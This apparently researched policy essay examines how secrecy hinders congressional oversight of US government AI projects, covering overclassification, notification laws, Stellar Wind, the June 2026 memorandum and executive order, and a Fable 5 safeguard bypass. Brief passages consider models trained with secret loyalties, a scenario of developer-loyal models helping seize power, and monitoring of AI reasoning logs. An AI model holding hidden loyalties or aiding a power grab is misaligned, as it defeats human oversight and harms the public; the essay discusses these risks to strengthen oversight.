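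A random sample of 400 documents would be enough to estimate the real share to within about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20, provided reviewers could agree on how much secrecy each document needed. Goitein has asked Congress to require agencies to carry out spot audits, which could supply such a sample.

The evidence that the US government classifies too much is much stronger than the evidence for how much it overclassifies. Official inquiries in 1956, 1957, 1958, 1970, 1985, 1994 and 1997 all found too much secrecy, though several began because someone already suspected a problem. Some examples are absurd, such as a wartime Navy report on shark attacks that stayed secret until 1958, although newspapers had already covered some of the attacks. In 2006 American diplomats classified a paragraph explaining how weddings work in Dagestan. Overclassification can also damage security.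 The 9/11 Commission concluded that excessive secrecy had made it harder for agencies to piece together the warnings before the September 11 attacks.

An overseer can't tell from the record of overclassification whether a particular AI file deserves its markings. Even if 90% of all secrets were unnecessary, the file might belong to the other 10%. The record justifies asking officials for reasons and makes "trust us, it's classified" a poor answer, but the overseer still has to go through the items.

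### The ban on classifying to hide wrongdoing

Executive Order 13526 bans classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment, but the ban has little force. According to Goitein, no official has ever faced serious consequences for wrongly classifying anything, and agencies have no way to identify those who do. Officials who fail to protect a secret face harsh penalties, so a nervous official will choose to classify.

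Officials have used secrecy in this way. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered that documents on human radiation experiments stay secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In the 1960s the FBI classified its wiretapping of Martin Luther King Jr. as Top Secret, although the purpose was to find discrediting material about his private life. Both cases predate the present order, but its ban did not prevent a similar dispute in 2019. In a call with the president of Ukraine, President Trump appeared to make American aid conditional on an investigation of Joe Biden's son. After a national security aide raised concerns about the call, a White House lawyer had the transcript moved to a highly classified server.

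The ban is hard to enforce partly because it depends on motive. A document that describes an illegal operation often names a real source or technical method, so the official who classified it can truthfully say that those needed protection. Proving that the official meant to hide the crime requires evidence of their motive, and that evidence may itself be secret.

So an overseer would do better not to argue about motive. The four questions apply whatever the official intended, and they allow the real source and the evidence of a crime to go into separate documents. If evidence of lawbreaking cannot be separated from a genuine secret, that is a reason to send it to a cleared investigator rather than withhold it from everyone.

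Congress has set a tougher standard before. Blanton told the Senate that, for records of President Kennedy's assassination, Congress required agencies to show that disclosure would do harm and had the review board weigh that harm against the public interest. Many other statutes protect intelligence sources and methods without this weighing, which Blanton considers one of the main causes of overclassification. For AI, a standard like the one for the Kennedy records could apply to the last four rows of the table, where the public interest is greatest and the danger is usually small.

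### Publishing a threshold while protecting the test

Governments have regulated dangerous technology openly without revealing everything they know about it. American export controls are the most useful precedent, as De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. For decades the government published the thresholds that brought a product under the rules, such as an encryption program's key length or a computer's performance, but classified its methods of assessing those products.

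An exporter could measure its own product against the published threshold and know whether it needed to deal with the government. The threshold might hint at which codes the government could break, but it did not reveal how. It also gave overseers a rule to check decisions against, so officials could not quietly tighten it for one company and loosen it for another.

For AI, an obvious candidate for such a number is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Earlier federal policy used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. Developers can measure this amount and predict it before training starts. But De Mooy regards it only as a way of deciding which models need a closer look. A developer can keep a training run just below the threshold, better algorithms can get more capability from the same amount of computation, and additional training that takes little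 computation can change what a finished model can do.

A threshold based on hacking ability would be closer to the actual danger, but it fits the precedent less well because a model's score depends on the test, whereas anyone can count the bits in a key. If officials publish the questions, developers can train for them, and if officials publish only a pass mark on a secret test, developers learn almost nothing. De Mooy suggests a compromise in which officials would keep the detailed tests secret but state publicly which kinds of ability trigger a review, what evidence they need and how they decide. This would also suit the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. She thinks classification should protect specific technical findings, but never the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended.

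### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Two AI discoveries about encryption became news in the same week, one published and the other secret, which made the effect of secrecy unusually easy to see. On November 30 Anthropic released papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic first shared the findings privately, and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Outside cryptographers then read the papers and found them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

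In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

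#### Who heard first

The companies told the US government first, "promptly" by their own account, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public learned about it on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the first reactions. Eight large technology companies endorsed faster adoption that night, and Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed and that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key encryption, was affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) noted that Prince soon retreated to advising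 people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention telling Congress in their joint statement. Legislators may have received a private briefing, but an overseer should not have to guess whether they did.

#### What outsiders could confirm

The best confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid, and affected algorithms in current use. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. A second government had vouched for the finding,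 but the public could not check either government's claim.

Experts tried to work out the rest from the wording. Within hours of the NSA's advice, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda compared the algorithms it discouraged with those it still allowed. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he concluded that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would not be urgent without a large advance in quantum hardware. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reached much the same reading in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), and added that AI had apparently made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem RSA depends on.

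These inferences may be right, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the standards or explained whether the attack weakened them or broke them completely. Without those details, people speculated fearfully. Soghoian understood that those who knew the answer had sworn to keep it secret and risked losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. He feared that panicked, rushed upgrades would take important systems down.

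A summary was enough for most of the public. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) advised ordinary users simply to keep their software up to date. Engineers needed more detail because they had to decide which systems to replace first.

#### When the reason for secrecy should lapse

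The answers to the four questions differ for different parts of this secret. A working attack method is dangerous in almost anyone's hands until the vulnerable systems are gone. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. Those dates suggest first reviewing the method's secrecy in mid-2027 and publishing it by default after 2030, or sooner if someone else publishes the attack or starts using it.

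New encryption cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded and may decrypt later, and Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. But keeping the attack secret for 75 years is hard to justify, because a government able to record traffic on that scale may well find the attack with its own AI. This is particularly so if Anthropic and OpenAI each found the same weakness, though neither company has made clear whether they did.

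The case for keeping the names of the affected algorithms secret is much weaker. Official confirmation would show attackers where to look, but Valsorda had already pointed to the likely target on the first day, and defenders need the names to set priorities. The names should be made public within weeks, once the main suppliers have replacements ready.

An overseer with a clearance should get the discovery dates and the list of people who knew right away. Anyone who can secretly break common encryption may be able to read the messages of political opponents, judges and journalists, so the overseer needs to know who had the method before the repairs and whether anyone used it on real traffic. There is no public evidence that anyone did. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to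 decide whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers the process biased toward secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the underlying mathematics. He wants people from outside the national security agencies to take part in these decisions.

The secrecy may soon extend from these findings to all AI cryptography research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's private efforts to a secret regulatory regime. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research. One option is to require security clearances for sensitive work, The Jerusalem Post reported in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research in their joint statement,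 citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A clearance rule would also let the executive branch choose which researchers could look for cryptographic weaknesses, and so who would be able to notice if it exploited one.

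## Learning that a secret government AI project exists and what it does

An overseer can sort a project's secrets only after learning the project exists. Congress has tried to deal with this by requiring officials to report projects without being asked, mostly in laws passed since the intelligence scandals of the 1970s. The main notification laws don't mention AI, so whether officials must report a secret AI project depends on which agency runs it, where it operates and what officials call it.

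### The general duty to report intelligence activities

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still in planning. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. The committees can object, but an agency can proceed without their approval.

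The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* places a similar duty on agency heads, who must also give either committee any material it requests, including an activity's legal basis. These duties apply only as far as they are consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Presidents have treated that phrase as permission to tell fewer people. A committee has a good reply in the general provisions, under which nothing in the National Security Act authorizes officials to withhold information from it on the grounds that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure.

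Agencies generally have 14 days to report an activity after deciding it is significant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019). Each agency makes that decision itself. It might report a new satellite but not a commercial AI model that has taken over half its analysts' work, because it regards the model as office software.

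For especially sensitive collection programs, the executive sometimes briefs only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, a group known as the "Gang of Four". These briefings are usually oral, and nobody takes notes or keeps a record. No statute or committee rule provides for them, and some critics consider them unlawful, but they continue because the committees' leaders accept them.

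### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must approve each one in a written finding. The finding names the agencies with a significant role and specifies whether outsiders, such as a company, will also have one. The full intelligence committees ordinarily receive the finding before the action starts.

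The president can limit the finding to the Gang of Eight in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". The president must then give written reasons, tell the other committee members that the finding exists, and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both committees or give the eight a new statement of reasons, and can keep renewing the restriction this way indefinitely. The president may also skip advance notice and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law doesn't define.

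No statute settles whether the committee leaders may share what they hear with their colleagues, or when cleared staff may have access to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complain that members cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to other committee members. Supporters answer that members can still take their concerns to the president and try to cut off funding.

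The definition of covert action also has broad exceptions. An AI system that secretly ran fake newspapers abroad would need a finding. The same system would not need one if its main purpose were gathering intelligence, if the FBI used it for traditional law enforcement, or if a commander used it in traditional military activities. Congress has worried that the military avoids the intelligence committees by overusing one such label, "operational preparation of the environment".

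The law bans covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. Someone planning to use AI for that purpose would be unlikely to report it to Congress in a finding, so Congress could use the ban as grounds to act only after learning of the plan some other way.

### Special access programs and the waiver

Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and waited 30 days. The law also calls for annual reports on each program's cost and milestones, but according to a note in the Code, this requirement ended on December 31, 2021. An overseer should find out whether the reports still arrive.

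If including information in a report would harm national security, the secretary of defense can leave it out and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Programs exempted this way are called "waived" and have become the most secret category. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) put the number of legislators who may learn of them at eight. The U.S. Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017) also gives the committees' staff directors access.

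The waiver covers the contents of reports and doesn't mention the 30-day notice. A committee member could therefore argue that the full committees must still be told that a waived program is about to start. Congress wrote a broader waiver for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code explicitly lets that agency's administrator waive both the notice and the wait.

An AI company's engineers may not be free to tell overseers what the government has left out. An earlier Department of Defense directive barred contractors from giving program material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the Pentagon's special access office. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) has since replaced that directive, and an overseer who wants to question a developer should check whether the new policy keeps the rule.

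The table compares the main duties and gives an example of an AI project that each could miss.

| Type of program | Who must hear, and when | How officials can narrow the notice | An AI project it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activity other than covert action | Intelligence committees, generally within 14 days of a decision that it is significant | By custom, to four committee leaders | A commercial model that the agency treats as office software |
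| Covert action | Intelligence committees, before it starts | To the Gang of Eight, or by giving notice late | A model used inside the United States |
| Intelligence "controlled access program" | Intelligence and appropriations committees and party leaders, before an agency sets it up | No waiver | New instructions for a model in an existing program |
| Pentagon special access program | Armed services and appropriations committees, 30 days before it starts | Details only to chairs and senior minority members | A project with ordinary Top Secret markings |
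| Nuclear weapons special access program | The same committees, 30 days before it starts | Even the notice can go only to chairs and senior minority members | One the administrator thinks too sensitive for full committees |
| Special access program in another department | Party leaders and relevant committees, 30 days before it starts | The same leaders and committees still get details left out of reports | A police tool that officials keep quiet without classifying |
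| Similar secret program anywhere else in government | Four party leaders, 30 days before it starts | No waiver | A company's own internal project |

Congress added the last row in 2022. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* extends to programs created at the president's direction, and it forbids spending on them until the agency has briefed the four leaders. A White House office could not legally run a secret AI program without telling leaders of both parties, but those four people would have to judge it without a committee's help.

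Congress has also made it harder to hide a program from it by moving the program. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, intelligence agencies must generally notify Congress before transferring a capability out of one of these programs. They can skip the notice to address an urgent counterintelligence problem or to keep access during a reorganization.

Even if officials complied fully with the laws in the table, Congress would learn mostly that a program exists, what it is for and what it costs. None of these laws requires officials to report whose instructions an AI system follows. A committee can ask about this without knowing of any particular project by sending every agency the same questions each year: which AI models run on its classified networks, who can change their instructions, and who outside the program reads the usage logs. Intelligence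 agencies have a legal duty to answer such requests from the intelligence committees, subject to the argument about "due regard".

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a huge secret kept from Congress. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, most of whom did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The Army hid the money in vague budget lines such as "expediting production", and no law required it to notify anyone.

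Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders about the atomic bomb on February 18, 1944, and four senators that June. By then, almost two years after the Army had taken over the project, seven of the 531 members of Congress had been told about it. They agreed to get its funding through Congress without a debate. In May 1945, five members of the House Appropriations Committee toured the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

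Senator Harry Truman had come across the project much earlier. He chaired a committee investigating waste in war spending, and its staff began asking about an enormous plant at Hanford, Washington, which was to make plutonium. On June 17, 1943, Stimson telephoned Truman and said the plant was part of a very important secret development, and that he was one of only two or three people in the world who knew about it. Truman told Stimson he didn't need to say another word and dropped the inquiry.

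Truman still found out about the weapon soon after the call. In July he wrote to a friend, a federal judge, that the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. He had learned this unofficially, and a briefing under secrecy rules might have kept him from repeating it. When he asked about the project again in March 1944, Stimson refused to let Truman's committee investigate. Truman received his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, 13 days after he became president and years after Soviet spies had learned about the bomb.

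Under today's law, the Pentagon would have had to notify Congress of the atomic bomb project earlier, 30 days before starting it. But if the Pentagon had treated the project as a waived program, about eight legislators might have known the details, only one more than Stimson had told by mid-1944. Truman would probably still have been shut out, because his special committee on waste is not among the committees the law names.

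Stimson was telling the truth, and there was a real danger that Germany would learn of the project. But Truman had no way to check what Stimson told him, and an official hiding an illegal AI project could make the same telephone call.

### Stellar Wind

Although Congress already had a right to full information about intelligence, the executive told very few people about a major surveillance program it started after the September 11 attacks. On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain communications and collect telephone and internet records without the usual court orders, under a program code-named Stellar Wind. The inspectors general of five agencies investigated the program and published their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* in July 2009.

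The NSA first briefed leaders of the intelligence committees about the program on October 25, 2001. The inspectors general counted about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff up to January 2007, only 17 of them before the *New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005. Until January 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance who knew about the program.

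The White House also controlled who in the Justice Department could know about the program. One lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the opinions that declared it legal. Until he left in May 2003, no one else in the office that issues the department's binding legal advice knew about the program, not even his supervisor. The department's inspector general called this reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found factual errors in Yoo's analysis.

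Yoo's successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found serious problems once they had access. In March 2004 James Comey, filling in for the sick attorney general, refused to certify the program as legal. Bush renewed it anyway with the White House counsel's signature. He agreed to change parts of it only after Comey, the FBI director and other officials prepared to resign.

Two more lawyers with full access to the program had a greater effect than all the early briefings of Congress. The legislators had few means of evaluating the program. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and could not evaluate it without consulting staff or counsel. He kept a sealed copy to prove that he had raised concerns, but the program continued.

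The Gang of Eight exception did not clearly apply, because collecting intelligence is not covert action. An agency that set up a similar program today as a controlled access program would have to notify both full intelligence committees. But Yoo had argued that Congress could not restrict the president's wartime surveillance. A president who accepts such an argument may also apply it to notification laws, which work best when officials want to comply.

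### Commercial models and the double black box

The government can take an AI model that millions of people use and run it on a classified network, so it no longer has to build its own in secret. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the Pentagon has made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A notice to Congress about such a project might describe a familiar product and leave out how officials have adapted it.

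The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the use of AI in classified national security decisions a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she explains that classification already hides these decisions from outsiders, and that even an AI system's users and programmers often cannot tell how it reached a recommendation. An overseer who gets past the classification may find that officials cannot explain the decision either.

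Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from Deeks's 2025 book, argues that government lawyers lose influence too. They can ask a human policymaker for reasons, but they may struggle to learn what factors an algorithm weighs or what data a contractor used to train it. Engineers with no legal training then make choices that lawyers and policymakers used to make. Even without modern AI, intelligence officials once misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misinformed the surveillance court about them.

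Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to detecting a seizure of power than the difficulty of understanding how an AI model works. If officials have told a model to put the president's orders above the law, those instructions are probably in plain English, and anyone allowed to read them would understand them. Understanding the model's inner workings matters more when someone has trained a secret loyalty into it.

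In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), Guariglia told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that combining proprietary and government secrecy can keep independent auditors and people suing the government from examining training data and surveillance uses. He also pointed out that the expense of surveillance used to protect most people from it. AI can now infer someone's religion or politics from scattered data without a team of agents to follow them.

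### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed who should set the limits on military AI. Anthropic's usage policy barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons that select and kill people without a human in the decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", regardless of company policy.

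The advocacy group Common Cause (2026) and two others described the conflict in a letter to congressional committees on February 26. Hegseth had given Anthropic until the end of that week to accept his terms. If it refused, he might declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for foreign adversaries, or use emergency powers under the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that its product was indispensable. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon applied the supply chain label, and the company sued.

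The letter argued that Anthropic was only asking the Pentagon to obey existing rules, but it overstated those rules. It said that Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires "meaningful human control". The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives commanders more discretion. Because it is a directive and not a law, the Pentagon can also change it without Congress.

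When a model may be used for "all lawful purposes", the executive's own lawyers usually decide which classified uses are lawful, and their opinions may be secret. The one lawyer whom the White House had asked about Stellar Wind said it was lawful. An overseer who hears that a model has only lawful uses should therefore ask to see the legal opinions.

### The June 2026 memorandum and the case against vendor limits

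President Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. They must make sure no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, the most senior officials must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

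The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and censorship, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. The civil liberties group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's promises on rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC has a point about enforcement, since the memorandum requires officials to report exceptions to the contract rule to two White House advisers but doesn't require any report to Congress. It called for a classified annex within 90 days, or by early September. It also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance.

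The existing notification laws still apply, so Congress can ask for the annex. It should also ask for the new rules on AI in national security systems, which, under the memorandum, must include reporting requirements.

The government has serious reasons not to want vendors limiting how it uses AI. Soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle or a model refused a legitimate order at the wrong moment. The memorandum also warns against depending on a single supplier. Voters can't remove a technology company's chief executive as they can a president, and many people who distrust Hegseth would not want such a company deciding how the country defends itself.

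A company that can secretly alter or disable military AI could help its own executives seize power, as in Forethought's scenario of a developer whose models are loyal to its chief executive. Requiring government approval for changes makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for the president to seize power, because it removes a company that might have refused to help. The memorandum addresses the danger from companies and leaves the danger from the president mostly to the executive branch's own lawyers and commanders.

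### Why a developer may not know what its model is doing

A developer can set limits on how a government uses its AI but have no way to check whether they are followed. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require "zero data retention", meaning that the developer keeps no record of what users ask or what the model answers. If the model runs on a classified network, the developer's ordinary monitoring tools may not reach it. Employees with security clearances may help maintain the system without needing to know what missions it is used for.

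The US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in Iran. A developer might learn of such uses from the news. So when a company says it knows of no misuse, an overseer should not treat that as evidence that there was none, and would do better to ask which records the company can see and who holds the rest.

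Limits trained into the model can still work when its developer cannot see the conversation, because the model itself can refuse an order. But officials might adapt the model or switch to one that obeys. They could also argue that a refusal counts as a company preventing use of the system, which the memorandum forbids. The memorandum's text is unclear on whether a refusal counts.

### Proposals for better notice

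Common Cause and its partners asked Congress to require regular reports on which AI capabilities the Pentagon has put into classified systems, which usage policies apply and how officials check compliance. These reports would fill the largest gap in current laws, which mostly track programs and money. Deeks goes further and suggests a law on high-risk national security AI modeled on the covert action statute. A senior official would have to sign off on each use, and Congress would need to decide whether to copy that statute's Gang of Eight exception. Deeks also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, who could help members in Rockefeller's position.

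Forethought wants the law to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to make them federal records. Other AI systems would search the logs for suspicious behavior and alert a body such as a congressional committee or the surveillance court. The Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit national security AI. Forethought also suggests limits on autonomous weapons, such as capping how much force one person can command with them or requiring several people to authorize their use.

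Automatic alerts are probably the most valuable of these ideas, because they would not depend on an official deciding that something was worth reporting. They would be hard to get right, though, because the officials running a program might control what enters the log, and a small committee staff would soon ignore the alerts if too many were false. Forethought argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than people because it "thinks out loud", but this helps only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

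Congress passes defense and intelligence bills every year, so these proposals could realistically become law as part of one. Forethought accepts that some rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. Keeping logs should cause little delay, though requiring several people to approve an urgent action could cause more.

### Outward traces of a hidden project

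Outsiders can sometimes detect a project that nobody has reported. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A secret frontier AI project might be detectable in a similar way if well-known researchers stopped publishing or left their companies without saying where they were going.

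A secret AI project that used 100,000 advanced chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including servers and cooling, would need 140 megawatts of electricity, roughly the average demand of 115,000 American homes. A power company would certainly notice, and satellite images would probably show the buildings and cooling equipment. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion.

The money would be easier to hide than the building. The United States spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence, so $3 billion for the project would be less than 3% of the published total. The Pentagon's public budget also contains classified line items worth billions of dollars. A committee that sees the classified figures is much more likely to find the project than a journalist who sees only the totals.

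These traces show a project's scale better than its purpose. The June memorandum calls for new high-security computing centers, more technical hiring and a reserve of outside AI experts, so an unusual building or a burst of recruitment now has an innocent explanation. Anyone looking for new buildings would also miss a project that adapts an existing model. A thousand chips would need only 1.4 megawatts and could go unnoticed in a government data center, and changing the instructions that determine whom a model obeys requires no new chips.

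Forethought proposes a public tracker of executive orders, AI purchases and agency directives, and systematic requests under the Freedom of Information Act. These could turn up contracts that Congress has missed, but Deeks notes that the act doesn't apply to contractors, and agencies can withhold properly classified records. An inspector general with access to the data centers could start from an inventory of the government's AI chips and ask what each group of chips is running, for whom and under which reported program. Any computing time that officials could not match to a reported program would be a reason to investigate.

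## The secret US review of frontier models since June 2026

Notification laws help with projects that Congress doesn't know about, but secrecy can also hide the details of a publicly known project. Since June 2026 the US government has been reviewing the most capable American AI models before their general release, but it has kept most of the rules and nearly all of the results secret.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

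President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The order is mostly about defending government computers and critical infrastructure against hackers who use AI. One section sets up the review and gave three bodies 60 days to create it: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

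They had to produce a set of tests and a framework for working with developers. The order calls the tests a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring a model's hacking ability and setting the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order isn't entirely clear on whether the threshold itself is classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that it is.

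The order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. Participation is voluntary, and the section states that it does not authorize licensing models or requiring approval before release.

The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the White House and other agencies. The preceding sentence mentions a threshold, the designation of models and the sharing of results, so it's unclear which of these the director determines. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, took this to mean that the director decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold. If so, the decision belongs to someone whose agency breaks into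 foreign networks and would have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

The order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before the developer releases it "to other trusted partners", though news reports often describe this as up to 30 days before public release. Access to a new model could therefore be limited to its developer and the government for a month, and then to them and the partners for an unlimited time.

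The order also doesn't limit officials to testing the model during those 30 days. It calls for "use" requirements but leaves them to the framework. This may be the most serious gap in the text for an overseer worried about exclusive access. Also, because the 30 days count back from a planned release, a model that a company intends to keep for itself might never enter the review.

### The halt to public assessments

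The Commerce Department already had an AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tested new models by agreement with their developers and published some of its findings. About a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

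Officials described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the order. It came amid fears that new models could help people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The fears were reasonable, but CAISI could have published scores and conclusions without the details. The pause also outlasted its stated reason, since officials finished the framework in August and CAISI was still not publishing its research in November.

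In July, CAISI and its British counterpart still released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. So the government was willing to publish at least one finding about hacking ability when the model was Chinese. The reason may be innocent, since anyone can download Kimi K3 and its testers had no American company's secrets to protect.

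Objections came from both parties. In a letter released on June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that CAISI's public reports on security holes in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Unlike Hickok, Budd read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers.

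Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements with companies, and the loss of two directors since April. One of them, the AI researcher Collin Burns, had lasted four days. Khanna writes in one paragraph that the other, Chris Fall, resigned, but in another he lists Fall among the people the White House ousted.

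Khanna wanted answers by September 1, but a letter from one legislator doesn't compel a reply. Officials could also stop the reports without breaking any rule, because CAISI had been publishing them by choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements giving the government access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

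### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On Friday, June 12, seven weeks before the framework was due, the government showed that it could stop a model without the framework. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with more safeguards for general use. That day Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards, according to a PBS News Hour report by Sy and Hudgins. By evening the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from both models.

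The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered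 export controls on latest AI models*.

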